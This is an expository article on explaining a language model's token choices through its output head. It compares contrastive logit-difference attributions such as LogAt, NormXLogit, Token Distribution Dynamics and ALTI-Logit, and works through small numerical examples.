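# Explaining a language model's word choice through its output head: scores for any target or foil token

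## From hidden states to scores for every word in the vocabulary

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could fill a given place in a text. Its last module, the output head, computes these probabilities from a vector, a list of numbers produced by the earlier layers. Researchers who want to explain why a model wrote "writes" rather than "write" can also use the output head to compute a per-label score for each input word, which measures how far that word supports one chosen candidate. There are two main ways to do this. A position readout applies the output head to the vector at an input word's own position, and a logit decomposition divides the predicted word's score among the input words. Both rely on a few steps of arithmetic at the end of the network. Whether the scores explain anything depends on whether an explanation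 has to match the model or convince a reader.

### The last steps of the computation

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and each layer then updates the vector at every token position. The vector for one position at one layer is called a hidden state.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer adds to the hidden state where an older kind of network would have replaced it. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block gathers information from other positions in the text; the feed-forward block then transforms each position separately. Both add their output to the vector that was already there. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, compare this running sum, the residual stream, to a highway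 that connects all the blocks. At the end of the last layer it holds

final state = embedding + all attention outputs + all feed-forward outputs.

The sum matters because the output head is essentially a single matrix multiplication, which distributes over addition. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) shows that a token's score is therefore also a sum, with one term for each component of the model.

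The full formula in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) normalises the final state before multiplying it by the matrix. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Llama 2 and other models use a variant, RMSNorm, that skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. With either method, doubling every entry of the final state barely changes the scores, so they depend almost entirely on the vector's direction rather than its length. Because the divisor depends on the whole vector, splitting the final state into a sum of terms splits the scores in the same way only if one treats the divisor as a fixed number. Many papers leave normalisation out of their formulas for simplicity.

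Let h stand for the final hidden state after normalisation. The unembedding matrix contains one vector u for every token in the vocabulary, each as long as h. To score a token, the model multiplies h and the token's vector entry by entry and adds up the products. The result is the token's logit:

z(token) = h · u(token)

(Some output heads also add a constant per token.) Logits can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

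p(token) = e^z(token) / sum of e^z over the whole vocabulary.

We can work through this by hand with a toy model that has two-dimensional hidden states and a vocabulary of three tokens. Suppose that after "The author often" the normalised state is h = (2, 1), where the first coordinate represents "a verb fits here" and the second represents "a singular form fits here".

| Token | Unembedding vector | Logit | e^logit | Probability |
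|---|---|---|---|---|
| writes | (1, 1) | 2 + 1 = 3 | 20.1 | 0.665 |
| write | (1, 0) | 2 + 0 = 2 | 7.4 | 0.245 |
| table | (0, 1) | 0 + 1 = 1 | 2.7 | 0.090 |

Real hidden states have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and none of them comes with a label. The arithmetic is the same.

### What a logit difference measures

Call the token whose choice needs explaining the target, and the alternative one compares it with the foil. Softmax divides both by the same total, so the total drops out of their ratio:

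p(target) / p(foil) = e^z(target) / e^z(foil) = e^(z(target) − z(foil))

Taking the logarithm of both sides gives

log [p(target) / p(foil)] = z(target) − z(foil) = h · (u(target) − u(foil)).

The logit difference therefore equals the log of the ratio of the two probabilities. In the toy model, the logit for "writes" is 1 higher than the logit for "write", so "writes" is e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as probable (0.665 / 0.245). A difference of 2 makes a token about 7.4 times as probable, and a difference of 3 about 20 times. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, a study of model errors on standard benchmarks, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyse only cases in which the difference exceeds 1. They reason that the preference is weak below that threshold, and that rounding in low-precision arithmetic alone can shift the logits by as much as 0.5.

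A single logit can't be interpreted this way. Adding 1 to every logit in the vocabulary leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the logit of 3 for "writes" is meaningful only relative to the other tokens' logits. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a guide to experiments that swap parts of a model's internal state, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer the logit difference for this reason and because it cancels whatever the two tokens have in common. In their example sentence, John and Mary go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone. Parts of the model that favour any name raise the logits of "Mary" and "John" alike, so their effect cancels in the difference.

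In the toy model, the first coordinate adds 2 to the logit of "writes", twice as much as the second coordinate does. But it also adds 2 to the logit of "write", so it doesn't affect the choice between them. The difference between their unembedding vectors is (0, 1), so only the second coordinate matters. When the foil is "table" instead, the difference is (1, 0) and only the first coordinate matters, even though the hidden state and the target are the same.

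We work with logits, even though probabilities are easier to picture, because the model's components add to logits. The effect of an addition on a probability depends on that probability's starting value. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

The logit difference also has limitations. It compares only two tokens. If we add a fourth token with a logit of 10 to the toy vocabulary, the probability of "writes" falls below 0.1%, but it is still 2.7 times as likely as "write". The difference can also grow because the foil's logit fell, not because the target's rose, which is why Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at the separate logits too.

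### Which position, and how many labels

In an autoregressive model, which writes text from left to right, the final state at position i gives the logits for token i+1. After "Can you stop the dog from", the next word comes from the state at "from". Applying the output head at "dog" gives scores for the word after "dog", not for "dog" itself, because training fitted that state to predict what follows. In a masked model such as BERT, a special mask token replaces a word, and the model predicts that word from the state at the mask, using the text on both sides.

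Developers often replace the output head that covers the vocabulary with a classification head, which has one output per label. *NormXLogit* (Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar, 2024), which scores input words through this last module, calls it the "head-on-top" and uses it on several standard datasets. SST-2 consists of sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs, labelled by whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). BERT-like models classify from the state at a special token that stands for the whole input, while autoregressive models usually use the state at the last token. *NormXLogit* treats predicting a word as classification with as many labels as the vocabulary has tokens.

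That is formally correct, but the number of labels changes what an explanation has to do. With two labels, there is only one possible foil. Evidence for "positive" counts equally against "negative", so one list of important words can explain both labels.

Three labels are already enough to break this. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, studied a classifier trained on MultiNLI and looked at word overlap, the case where every content word of the second sentence also occurs in the first. They removed the linear traces of this property from the classifier's final vector, kept only the direction in which two labels' vectors differ, and measured how far the share of "entailment" in the two labels' joint probability fell. The scale runs from −1 to 1. Against "neutral" the effect was 0.433; against "contradiction" it was 0.006. The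 classifier's predictions on sentence pairs with full overlap fit this well: 64.4% entailment, 29.2% contradiction and only 6.3% neutral. So a list that gives overlap as a reason for "entailment" is correct for one foil and close to empty for the other. (The test covers only information that the last layer can read off linearly; earlier layers may have used overlap in ways it misses.)

### "Barking" instead of what?

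A vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and any token other than the target can serve as a foil. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, argue that a single list of important words fails to explain the choice of a token because that choice settles many things at once, including part of speech, number, tense and meaning. A single list mixes the evidence for all of them.

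Their example is the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". They first scored the input words with a common method, gradient × input, which multiplies each word's embedding by the rate at which the target's score changes with that embedding. Such scores usually give the most weight to the word just before the prediction, here "from". That word partly explains the choice, because a verb after "from" needs its "-ing" ending, which rules out "bark". But "crying" and "walking" have the ending too, so "from" cannot be why the model preferred "barking" to either of them.

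Yin and Neubig then applied the same method to the difference between the target's score and the foil's. With "crying" as the foil, the word that raised this difference for "barking" was "dog", since dogs typically bark rather than cry. With "walking" as the foil, it was "stop", since barking is a nuisance and people want to stop it more often than walking. The method gave different but sensible explanations of the same prediction, depending on the foil.

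The question has the form "why P rather than Q?", which the philosopher Peter Lipton analyzed in an influential paper, *Contrastive Explanation* (1990). According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a survey of how people explain things to one another, Lipton called P the "fact" and Q the "foil". Work on language models usually calls the fact the "target". A contrastive question is often easier to answer than a plain "why P?". In Miller's example, having six legs is enough to explain why an animal is labeled a beetle rather than a spider, although an animal needs much more than six legs to be a beetle. Lipton also required the fact and foil to have largely similar histories, so that their differences stand out. The choice of a token meets this condition unusually well because the output head scores the target and foil from the same hidden state.

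The drawback is that someone has to pick the foil. People who ask "why P?" tend to leave the foil unstated, and a reader may have a different one in mind from the one the explanation uses. Jacovi and colleagues, in their work on classifiers, treat this as a main reason to state the foil explicitly.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

The persuasiveness of the "barking" explanations is a reason for care, since anyone who knows dogs would have pointed to "dog" without looking at GPT-2. Such examples make it easy to confuse two properties that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output.

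An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. If a second model is trained to imitate explanations that people wrote, its explanations will sound right, but nothing in the training ties them to the first model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who sees a prediction of whether an offender will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. A faithful account of the MultiNLI classifier would have to mention word overlap, which few people would accept as a good reason for concluding that one sentence follows from another.

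An explanation can help people without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would learn to trust the highlighted content words and would make better decisions, though by design the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither human judgement nor human-supplied labels should play a part in measuring faithfulness, since these bring in ideas about what the model ought to have used. This demanding rule counts against the most natural test of the "barking" scores, which is to check whether they highlight the word a person would pick.

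Researchers therefore measure the two properties differently. They often approximate plausibility by how well the highlights agree with the words human annotators marked as relevant. To measure faithfulness, they remove the highlighted words and check how much the model's confidence in its prediction drops, a quantity called comprehensiveness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) compares three kinds of highlights: single tokens, pairs of tokens, and pairs of longer text spans. The pairs of spans did best on most measures, but there was a trade-off between their comprehensiveness and their agreement with the annotators.

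An explanation shorter than the computation itself leaves something out, so it can't be faithful in every respect. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or even single input, rather than whether it is faithful. A method might be faithful enough when a model classifies the sentiment of film reviews but not when it answers questions.

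## Applying the output head at each input word's position

An ordinary prediction applies the output head to a single hidden state, such as the one at the mask. But the last layer produces a hidden state for every input token, and these vectors all have the same number of entries, so the head can process any of them. At "sister" in "The sister of doctors", it gives a score to every token in the vocabulary, including "writes" and "write". A position readout treats these numbers as per-label scores for "sister".

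### LogAt and NormXLogit

Abbasi and colleagues call their position readout LogAt, for "logit attribution". In a BERT classifier, the head first predicts a label from the special token for the whole input, the classification token. The head then reads the final state at each input word, and the word's score is the logit that the predicted label receives there:

LogAt(word, label) = the label's logit when the head reads the word's final state.

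A word's score for any other label is that label's logit at the same position, so one run of the model scores every word for every label. Abbasi and colleagues also interpret the sign, treating a word with a positive logit for "positive" as evidence for that label and a word with a negative logit as evidence against it.

The reasoning behind LogAt starts from the classification token, whose embedding is the same for every input. Any difference in its final state between two sentences must therefore come from the other words, through attention. Training leads the model to attend to the words that matter for the task. Abbasi and colleagues infer that the classification token ends up most similar to those words, and they use the head to identify them.

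Some models output a single number instead of a score per label. For STS-B, one of the datasets, the model predicts how similar two sentences are on a scale from 0 to 5. Here LogAt scores a word by the absolute distance between the head's output at that word and its output at the classification token. If the model predicts 4.2, a word whose state also gives 4.2 scores 0, and a word whose state gives 1.0 scores 3.2. Oddly, if we rank the words from the highest score down, as in classification, the words whose outputs are furthest from the prediction come first, which is the opposite of what the reasoning about similarity would suggest. We could rank them from the lowest score up, but that would conflict with the next step of the method.

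That next step multiplies each LogAt score by the norm (the length) of the word's input embedding:

NormXLogit(word, label) = norm of the word's embedding × LogAt(word, label).

Suppose that in a film review "film" has logits of 2.5 for "positive" and 1 for "negative", and an embedding of norm 1. "Great" has logits of 2 and −1, and an embedding of norm 1.5. LogAt ranks "film" above "great" as support for "positive". NormXLogit multiplies each logit by the norm, which puts "great" (3) above "film" (2.5), and most readers would find this order more sensible. The multiplication doesn't change which label either word favours. "Great" scores 2 for "positive" and −1 for "negative" before it, and 3 and −1.5 after it, while the scores for "film" stay the same because its norm is 1.

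This holds in general, because the method multiplies all of a word's logits by the same positive norm. The norm therefore can't change the order of the labels at that word or the sign of any logit or logit difference. It can move "sister" above or below "doctors" in the ranking for "writes", but if the state at "sister" gives "write" the higher logit, no norm will make "sister" support "writes" instead. For the question "why this token rather than that one?", LogAt determines which token each word supports, and the norm only scales the strength of that support. The norm scales negative logits too, so if two words have the same slightly negative logit, the one with the larger norm ranks lower.

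Abbasi and colleagues give two reasons why the norm should help. The first comes from *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain* (2023), in which Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira found that embeddings with larger norms belong to words that carry more information, typically rare ones. A ranking that favours such words will tend to put "mediocre" above "the". The second is that attention forms weighted sums of transformed vectors, so a longer vector should contribute more to the sum. This argument is weaker because Llama 2, one of the models they test, normalises every vector before each attention block, so doubling an embedding's length doesn't double what the first attention block passes on. The norm may still be a useful guide to which words matter, but it would then reflect how rare a word is more than what the model did with this sentence.

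### One model, two rankings

A single logit has no fixed zero point. This is a more serious problem for a position readout because the zero point can shift by a different amount at each position.

Take a language model and add one vector c to the unembedding vector of every token. The logit of a token becomes

h · (u(token) + c) = h · u(token) + h · c.

At any given position, the extra term h · c adds the same amount to every token's logit, so softmax cancels it. The altered model therefore gives every token the same probability as the original model for every possible text.

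But the extra term depends on h, and each input word has its own h. Suppose the unembedding vectors are (1, 0) for "writes" and (0, 1) for "write", and the final states are (2, 1) at "sister" and (1, 2) at "doctors". Adding c = (0, 3) changes the unembedding vectors to (1, 3) and (0, 4).

| Position | "writes", original | "write", original | Difference | "writes", shifted | "write", shifted | Difference |
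|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sister | 2 | 1 | +1 | 5 | 4 | +1 |
| doctors | 1 | 2 | −1 | 7 | 8 | −1 |

According to LogAt, "sister" is the main support for "writes" in the original model, by 2 to 1, but "doctors" is the main support in the shifted model, by 7 to 5. The models behave identically, so at most one of these rankings can explain their behaviour, and we can't tell which from the behaviour itself. The target's logit minus the foil's, however, is +1 at "sister" and −1 at "doctors" in both models.

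The shift c can change the signs of the scores as well as their ranking. With c = (0, −3), the scores for "writes" become −1 at "sister" and −5 at "doctors", so both words now appear to lower the token's score. The same problem affects classifiers, where one can add c to every label's vector. Multiplying by the embedding norm, as NormXLogit does, doesn't help because the logits being multiplied have already been shifted.

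The loss that trains a language model depends on the matrix only through the probabilities, so the data do not determine c. Which of the shifted copies a trained model ends up with depends on the starting values, the optimiser and any penalty on large weights. Some models also use the same matrix to look up the input embeddings. Shifting it would then change the inputs too, so the equivalent copy needs a separate matrix for the output. That makes the copy less natural as a product of training, but it still computes the same function.

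The shift doesn't affect probabilities, so it matters whether LogAt uses logits or probabilities. The general definition uses logits, and so do the scores for film reviews and sentence pairs. For the grammar tests on RoBERTa, a masked model similar to BERT, the first version of Abbasi and colleagues' paper (2024) defines an input word's score as the target's probability at that word's position. The published version (2025) is less explicit. It mentions a probability distribution at each word, then calls LogAt of the target the word's score.

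Probabilities bring another difficulty, however, because the probability of "writes" at "sister" depends on the scores of all the other tokens at that position. A masked model's state at a visible word usually gives most of the probability to that word. If the head gives "sister" 0.99 at its own position, "writes", "write" and the rest of the vocabulary share the remaining 0.01, and the ranking of input words will partly reflect how much probability is left over at each position. The logit difference avoids both difficulties.

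RoBERTa also complicates the formula because its output head contains more than a matrix, although Abbasi and colleagues describe the head in this test as "also known as the unembedding matrix". In the code of MindNLP, a software library that implements the model, the hidden state first goes through a dense layer, which multiplies it by a matrix of its own. It then goes through GELU, a smooth function that suppresses negative entries, and layer normalisation. Finally, the code multiplies the result by the vocabulary matrix and adds a constant for each token. A position readout should apply the whole head, because RoBERTa never multiplies the raw hidden state by the vocabulary matrix. The shift argument still holds if h stands for the vector that reaches the vocabulary matrix, since h · c is again the same for every token at that position.

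### Token Distribution Dynamics

LogAt uses the score at each word. *Unveiling and Manipulating Prompt Influence in Large Language Models* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduces Token Distribution Dynamics (TDD), which uses the change in score from one word to the next. TDD builds on the "logit lens", which the blog post *interpreting GPT* introduced as a way to apply the head to intermediate layers. TDD needs only the last layer and uses probabilities throughout.

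TDD is designed for autoregressive models, in which the state at a word depends only on that word and the ones before it. The readout at the third word is therefore exactly what the model would predict if the prompt ended there. This makes TDD better justified than LogAt is in BERT, where the head's output at an ordinary word does not correspond to any prediction by the model. Feng and colleagues tested five model families and found that the head gives sensible candidates at every input position. For instance, LLaMA 2's head gives "themselves" after "Some boys discover".

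The forward variant of TDD takes the difference between target and foil after each word,

r(i) = p(target after the first i words) − p(foil after the first i words),

and credits each word with the change that comes with it:

forward score of word i = r(i) − r(i−1), with r(0) = 0.

Feng and colleagues illustrate the method with the prompt "Tracy praises those lucky", which the model continues with "guys" rather than "guy". The probabilities below are invented.

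| Words read so far | p("guys") | p("guy") | Difference | Forward score of the last word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracy | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Tracy praises | 0.002 | 0.004 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Tracy praises those | 0.060 | 0.002 | 0.058 | +0.060 |
| Tracy praises those lucky | 0.200 | 0.005 | 0.195 | +0.137 |

The four scores add up to 0.195, the difference in the actual prediction. They always will, because every intermediate value enters the sum once with a plus and once with a minus:

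r(1) + [r(2) − r(1)] + [r(3) − r(2)] + [r(4) − r(3)] = r(4).

This is a telescoping sum, so the total would be the same whatever the intermediate values were. A correct total therefore doesn't show that the method has divided the prediction correctly among the words. If we replace the 0.058 in the third row with 0.150, the share for "those" rises by 0.092, the share for "lucky" falls by 0.092, and the sum stays at 0.195.

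In this example the shares look wrong. "Lucky" gets more than twice the credit of "those", although it goes equally well with "guy" and "guys". (Feng and colleagues' own illustration credits mainly "those"; these numbers show how the result could differ.) After "those", many words could follow, including adjectives, so "guys" has only a small probability. A noun is much more likely after "lucky", so both probabilities rise and the difference between them grows. Their ratio changes little, since "guys" is 30 times as likely as "guy" after "those" and 40 times as likely after "lucky". With logit differences in place of probability differences, the four scores would be 0, −0.69, +4.09 and +0.29. These scores also telescope, and they give nearly all the credit to "those".

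Changing the scale doesn't remove the underlying difficulty, which is that each step of the forward variant changes two things at once. When the model reads "lucky", the context gains a word, and the position being predicted moves from the fourth word to the fifth. The change in the difference reflects both, and Feng and colleagues write only that it can be "roughly attributed" to the new word. Their appendix gives an example where this approximation is less accurate. In "This design is quite novel and fantastic. I really", we may want to know why the model continues with "like" rather than "hate". The words "novel" and "fantastic" are good reasons, but neither "like" nor "hate" could plausibly follow "is" or "novel", so the readouts at those positions provide little information about the choice.

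For this reason they also propose a backward variant. It starts with the last word of the prompt alone and adds the earlier words one at a time, from right to left:

s(i) = p(target after words i to n) − p(foil after words i to n),

backward score of word i = s(i) − s(i+1), with s(n+1) = 0.

Now the model always predicts what comes after the end of the prompt, and only the context changes. The backward scores also telescope, and they add up to s(1), the difference after the full prompt, just as the forward scores do. Another invented example, for "writes" against "write", shows how differently the two methods can divide this total among the input words.

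| Word | Difference reading up to this word | Forward score | Difference reading from this word on | Backward score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.020 | +0.002 |
| sister | 0.010 | +0.010 | 0.018 | +0.026 |
| of | 0.000 | −0.010 | −0.008 | +0.003 |
| doctors | 0.020 | +0.020 | −0.011 | −0.011 |

A verb can follow "The sister", and at that point "writes" has a small lead over "write". No verb can follow "of", so the lead disappears and "of" receives a negative score that is unrelated to singular or plural. A verb can follow "doctors", and the forward variant attributes the whole lead of "writes" to this plural noun, even though it is the only word in the prompt that supports "write". The backward variant gives "doctors" a negative score and "sister" the highest score.

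The backward variant needs one run of the model per word, while the forward variant needs only one run in total. The backward variant also feeds the model fragments such as "of doctors", which are unusual ways to begin a text, and the model's response to a fragment may be a poor guide to how it handles the whole sentence. If two words affect the choice only in combination, the direction of reading determines which one gets the credit. Setting aside the moving position, the forward variant credits the later word and the backward variant credits the earlier one, because the effect appears only once both words are present.

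The third variant, bidirectional TDD, adds the forward and backward scores. Feng and colleagues justify this by analogy with neural networks that read a text in both directions. The sum gives the two words of such a pair equal credit, which seems fair. It also counts the final difference twice, so the scores in the last example add up to 0.040. Halving them would correct the total without changing the ranking. But bidirectional TDD keeps half of the forward variant's problem with moving positions. In the example, "doctors" gets +0.009, which still counts in favor of "writes".

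TDD also works without a foil, by setting the foil's probability to zero, and with several targets and foils, by combining their probabilities. Feng and colleagues use several of each to find words in a prompt that provoke toxic continuations, with a list of toxic words as targets and all other tokens as foils. If P is the total probability of the toxic words and one adds up the foils' probabilities, the foils total 1 − P and the difference is 2P − 1. At each step, the difference changes by twice the change in P, so the foils add nothing to the explanation, but they do distort the starting point. When P is small, the first word of the prompt gets a forward score close to −1 and the last word a backward score close to −1, whatever those words are. Someone who wants to explain a toxic word would learn more from a foil that could have taken its place.

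### What a position resembles and what it sends

RoBERTa predicts "writes" or "write" from the state at the mask. "Sister" can influence that prediction only through what the attention blocks carry from its position to the mask, directly or through other words. Whatever the foil or scale, both methods measure what the state at "sister" resembles or predicts, not what the attention blocks carry from there to the mask.

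*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) gives a formula for the direct part of what a position sends. An attention block consists of several attention heads (no relation to the output head). Each of them assigns a weight to every position it can read and computes a vector, called the value vector, from the state there. Leaving normalisation aside, one position's contribution to a token's logit through one attention head is

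attention weight × (value vector after the attention head's output matrix) · u(token).

If the attention weight is zero, so is the direct contribution, however closely the state at that position resembles "writes". A position can also contribute strongly to "writes" when its state does not resemble it. The value vector is a transformed version of the state, and the transformation may pick out a small part of it, such as the part that marks "sister" as singular, while the readout depends mostly on other parts. In an autoregressive model, the state at "sister" is used to predict the next word, which might well be "of".

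The objection is stronger for the last layer, because its attention block uses the states from the previous layer and no block follows it. The prediction at the mask therefore doesn't use the final state at "sister". Replacing that state with random numbers would change the LogAt score of "sister" but not the model's choice between "writes" and "write". Training also doesn't necessarily make these states meaningful when the head is applied to them. According to its documentation, Keras' *MaskedLMHead layer*, another implementation of such a head, selects the states at the positions to be predicted and ignores the others. A classifier that reads only the classification token learns only from errors at that token.

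A LogAt score can still be informative because the final state at "sister" and the state at the mask both depend on the earlier states at "sister", so we may learn something about one from the other. Whether this holds for the model is an empirical question, and Abbasi and colleagues give two reasons to expect it.

One reason Abbasi and colleagues give for applying the output head at each input word's position is that words keep their identity. They cite Kobayashi and colleagues' *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021), which separates two effects of an attention block on a position: preserving what was already there and mixing in information from other words. Preservation is the stronger effect, mainly because of the residual stream. Abbasi and colleagues conclude that the final states still represent the original words, and that the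 logits directly reflect each word's contribution.

The first half of this conclusion is reasonable, but the second doesn't follow from it. Preservation shows that the state at "sister" is mostly about "sister", but we still don't know how much of that reached the mask. The idea of a direct reflection also fits poorly with the paper's explanation of a weaker result. When only the top-ranked words were kept, the method often did worse than its rivals, and the paper's explanation is that words often matter through their interactions with the context.

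Their other reason is that the classification token is similar to the words it draws on. This does concern what one position sends to another, but even if the classification token comes to resemble every important word, it may also resemble words that sent it nothing. In "A great movie", the states at "movie" and at the classification token may both absorb the praise from "great", so they resemble each other and "movie" gets a high score for "positive". In an autoregressive classifier such as Llama 2, a word's state can absorb information only from earlier words. The two reasons are also in some tension. If preservation dominated at the classification token as well, its final state would consist largely of its own starting embedding, which is the same for every sentence, and the resemblance to important words would have to come from the smaller remainder.

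Abbasi and colleagues also found that removing the words NormXLogit ranks highest usually lowers the model's confidence more than removing the words gradient methods select. In the grammar tests, LogAt aligns with the evidence words better for the target than for the foil. These results are evidence that the scores correlate with something the model uses. But in the same grammar tests, the scores for the token "plural", which was not a candidate for the mask, located the evidence words even better than the scores for the target did. This is easier to explain if LogAt measures what a state resembles than if it measures support for the word the model chose.

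More recent work casts doubt on whether each position's state preserves information about its own input, at least outside text. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, study models that divide an image into patches and process them in one sequence with the words of a question. If each patch's state still represents its own part of the image, reading the probability of "cat" at every patch should produce a map of where the cat is. In the model Qwen2.5-VL, these maps often work badly. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki attribute this to the attention layers, which spread local information from the patches into the text tokens. They sharpen the maps considerably by adding a training loss that raises the probability of "cat" at patches inside a box around the cat and lowers it at all others.

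The result means that researchers need to check, for each kind of model, the claim that words keep their identity in masked models. It doesn't refute the claim, because image patches are not words and a model that answers questions about pictures differs greatly from RoBERTa. The result also shows how a position readout can miss an input's contribution. If the information about the cat moved from the patches to the text tokens in an early layer, the patches may have contributed a great deal to the answer "cat" even though their final states contain hardly any trace of it.

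## Dividing the predicted token's logit among the input words

A position readout scores "sister" from a final state that the prediction may not use. A logit decomposition avoids this problem by starting from the state that produces the prediction, at the mask or the last token of the prompt. Dividing that state's score among layers, attention heads or neurons takes little more than arithmetic, but dividing it among input words requires assumptions that differ between methods.

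### Direct logit attribution

Because the residual stream is a running sum, a token's logit is a sum too:

z(token) = embedding · u(token) + sum of (attention output · u(token)) + sum of (feed-forward output · u(token)).

Each term is the number of logits that one component adds to the token's score or takes away from it. This is direct logit attribution, which Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, traces to work by Elhage and colleagues in 2021. Suppose the state (2, 1) in the toy model is the sum of three outputs:

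| Component | Output | Logits for "writes" | Logits for "write" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Attention | (0.5, 1.5) | 2 | 0.5 | +1.5 |
| Feed-forward | (1, −0.5) | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Final state | (2, 1) | 3 | 2 | +1 |

The feed-forward block raises the logit of "writes", but it raises the logit of "write" more. Like LogAt's scores, the columns for single logits have no fixed zero point. Adding (0, 3) to every unembedding vector changes the feed-forward block's contribution to "writes" from 0.5 to −1 but does not change the last column.

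The same arithmetic works for smaller pieces such as neurons, because a feed-forward block's output is a sum over neurons, each of which multiplies a fixed vector by its current activation. In *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) multiplied these fixed vectors by the unembedding vectors of pairs such as "movie" and "movies". In GPT-2 they found a neuron that on average favours singular nouns after "this" or "that", as in "William described this", and another that favours plural nouns after "these" or "those". Such clear findings are not typical. According to Oskin, a token's attribution in an ordinary transformer is spread over about a thousand small pieces.

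Direct logit attribution measures only what each component adds directly to a token's logit. An early attention block may add nothing to the logit of "writes" but still supply the information that a later block uses to raise it. The method then gives all the credit to the later block. It also assigns credit to components rather than input words, so it can show that a neuron raised the logit of "movie" but not that the neuron was responding to "this".

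### Where the arithmetic needs an assumption

The first complication is the final normalisation, which can make a word's share of the logit differ from the amount the logit would fall if we deleted the word's part. Suppose the state before normalisation is (7, 1), with (6, 0) coming from one word and (1, 1) from everything else. RMSNorm divides the state by its root mean square, √((49 + 1)/2) = 5, and gives (1.4, 0.2). For a token with the unembedding vector (1, 0), the logit is 1.4, and the word's share of it is 6/5 = 1.2. The shares add up exactly to the logit because every part has the same divisor. But if we deleted the word's part, the remaining (1, 1) would have a root mean square of 1, so the logit would be 1, a drop of only 0.4, or a third of the word's share.

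Attention requires a bigger assumption, that the attention weights are constants. With the weights fixed, an attention block's output is a weighted sum with one term per input position, so we can divide it exactly. But the weights depend on the words. The model computes them by comparing a query vector at the reading position with a key vector at each position it can read from, then applying softmax. If a word's only role is to make the last position attend to "sister" instead of "doctors", a method that treats the weights as constants gives that word no credit, even though the prediction depends on it.

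Feed-forward blocks are harder still because their neurons are not linear. Imagine a neuron that squares positive inputs and returns 0 for negative ones. "Sister" sends it 3 and "doctors" sends it −1, so its total input is 2 and its output is 4. Suppose also that each unit of output adds one logit to the difference between "writes" and "write". The neuron then contributes exactly 4 logits, but the arithmetic doesn't tell us how many of them belong to "sister". Without "sister" the output would be 0, and without "doctors" it would be 9. (Common activation functions curve less than this one, which makes the problem milder but doesn't remove it.)

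### Logit and ALTI-Logit

Ferrando and colleagues propose two methods that divide the attention blocks' contributions to the logit among the input words, but not those of the feed-forward blocks. Both methods start at the position that makes the prediction. In each layer, they sum an input position's direct contributions to the token's logit across all the attention heads, and this sum is the position's update.

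The simpler method, Logit, adds up the updates from one position over all layers and credits the total to the word at that position. This is correct if the state at "sister" contains only "sister" in every layer, which is close to the assumption behind LogAt. Logit has the advantage of counting only what the attention blocks carried to the prediction.

ALTI-Logit drops the assumption that states keep to their own words. It treats each state as a weighted average of the states one layer below:

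state at position i = sum over j of c(i, j) × previous state at position j, where the weights c(i, j) add up to 1.

The weights come from ALTI, an earlier method by the same group. ALTI measures the distance between the vector from each position and the attention block's whole output, and gives closer vectors larger weights. A procedure called rollout then multiplies the weights across layers to get each input word's share of every state. If a state takes half of its content from position 2, and position 2 was half "upon" one layer earlier, that path contributes a quarter of the state's content. ALTI-Logit multiplies each update by these shares and adds up the results over all positions and layers.

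Ferrando and colleagues illustrate one such step with "time" as the next token, as in "Once upon a time". The state at the second position adds 10 logits to "time" and the state at the third adds 4. "Upon" makes up 1/2 of the second state and 1/4 of the third, so its credit is

10 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/4 = 5 + 1 = 6 logits.

Logit would assign all 10 logits to "upon", the word at the second position. ALTI-Logit assigns the other 8 of these 14 logits to the other words mixed into the two states.

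For a contrastive explanation one subtracts the foil's score from the target's:

score(word, target rather than foil) = score(word, target) − score(word, foil).

After "A report about the Impressionists", GPT-2 prefers "has" to "have", and dividing the logit among the input words attributes this preference to "report". In grammar tests, the two methods matched the evidence words better overall than gradients and erasure did.

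The subtraction affects only the updates, though. A word's share in a state is the same for the target and the foil, so ALTI-Logit can credit the wrong word. Suppose a state is the sum of (0, 4) from "sister" and (4, 0) from "doctors", so each word has a share of one half. With the toy difference vector (0, 1), the state adds 4 logits to "writes" over "write", all of them from "sister". ALTI-Logit would give 2 to each word. It would never give them opposite signs, because both receive a positive share of the same number.

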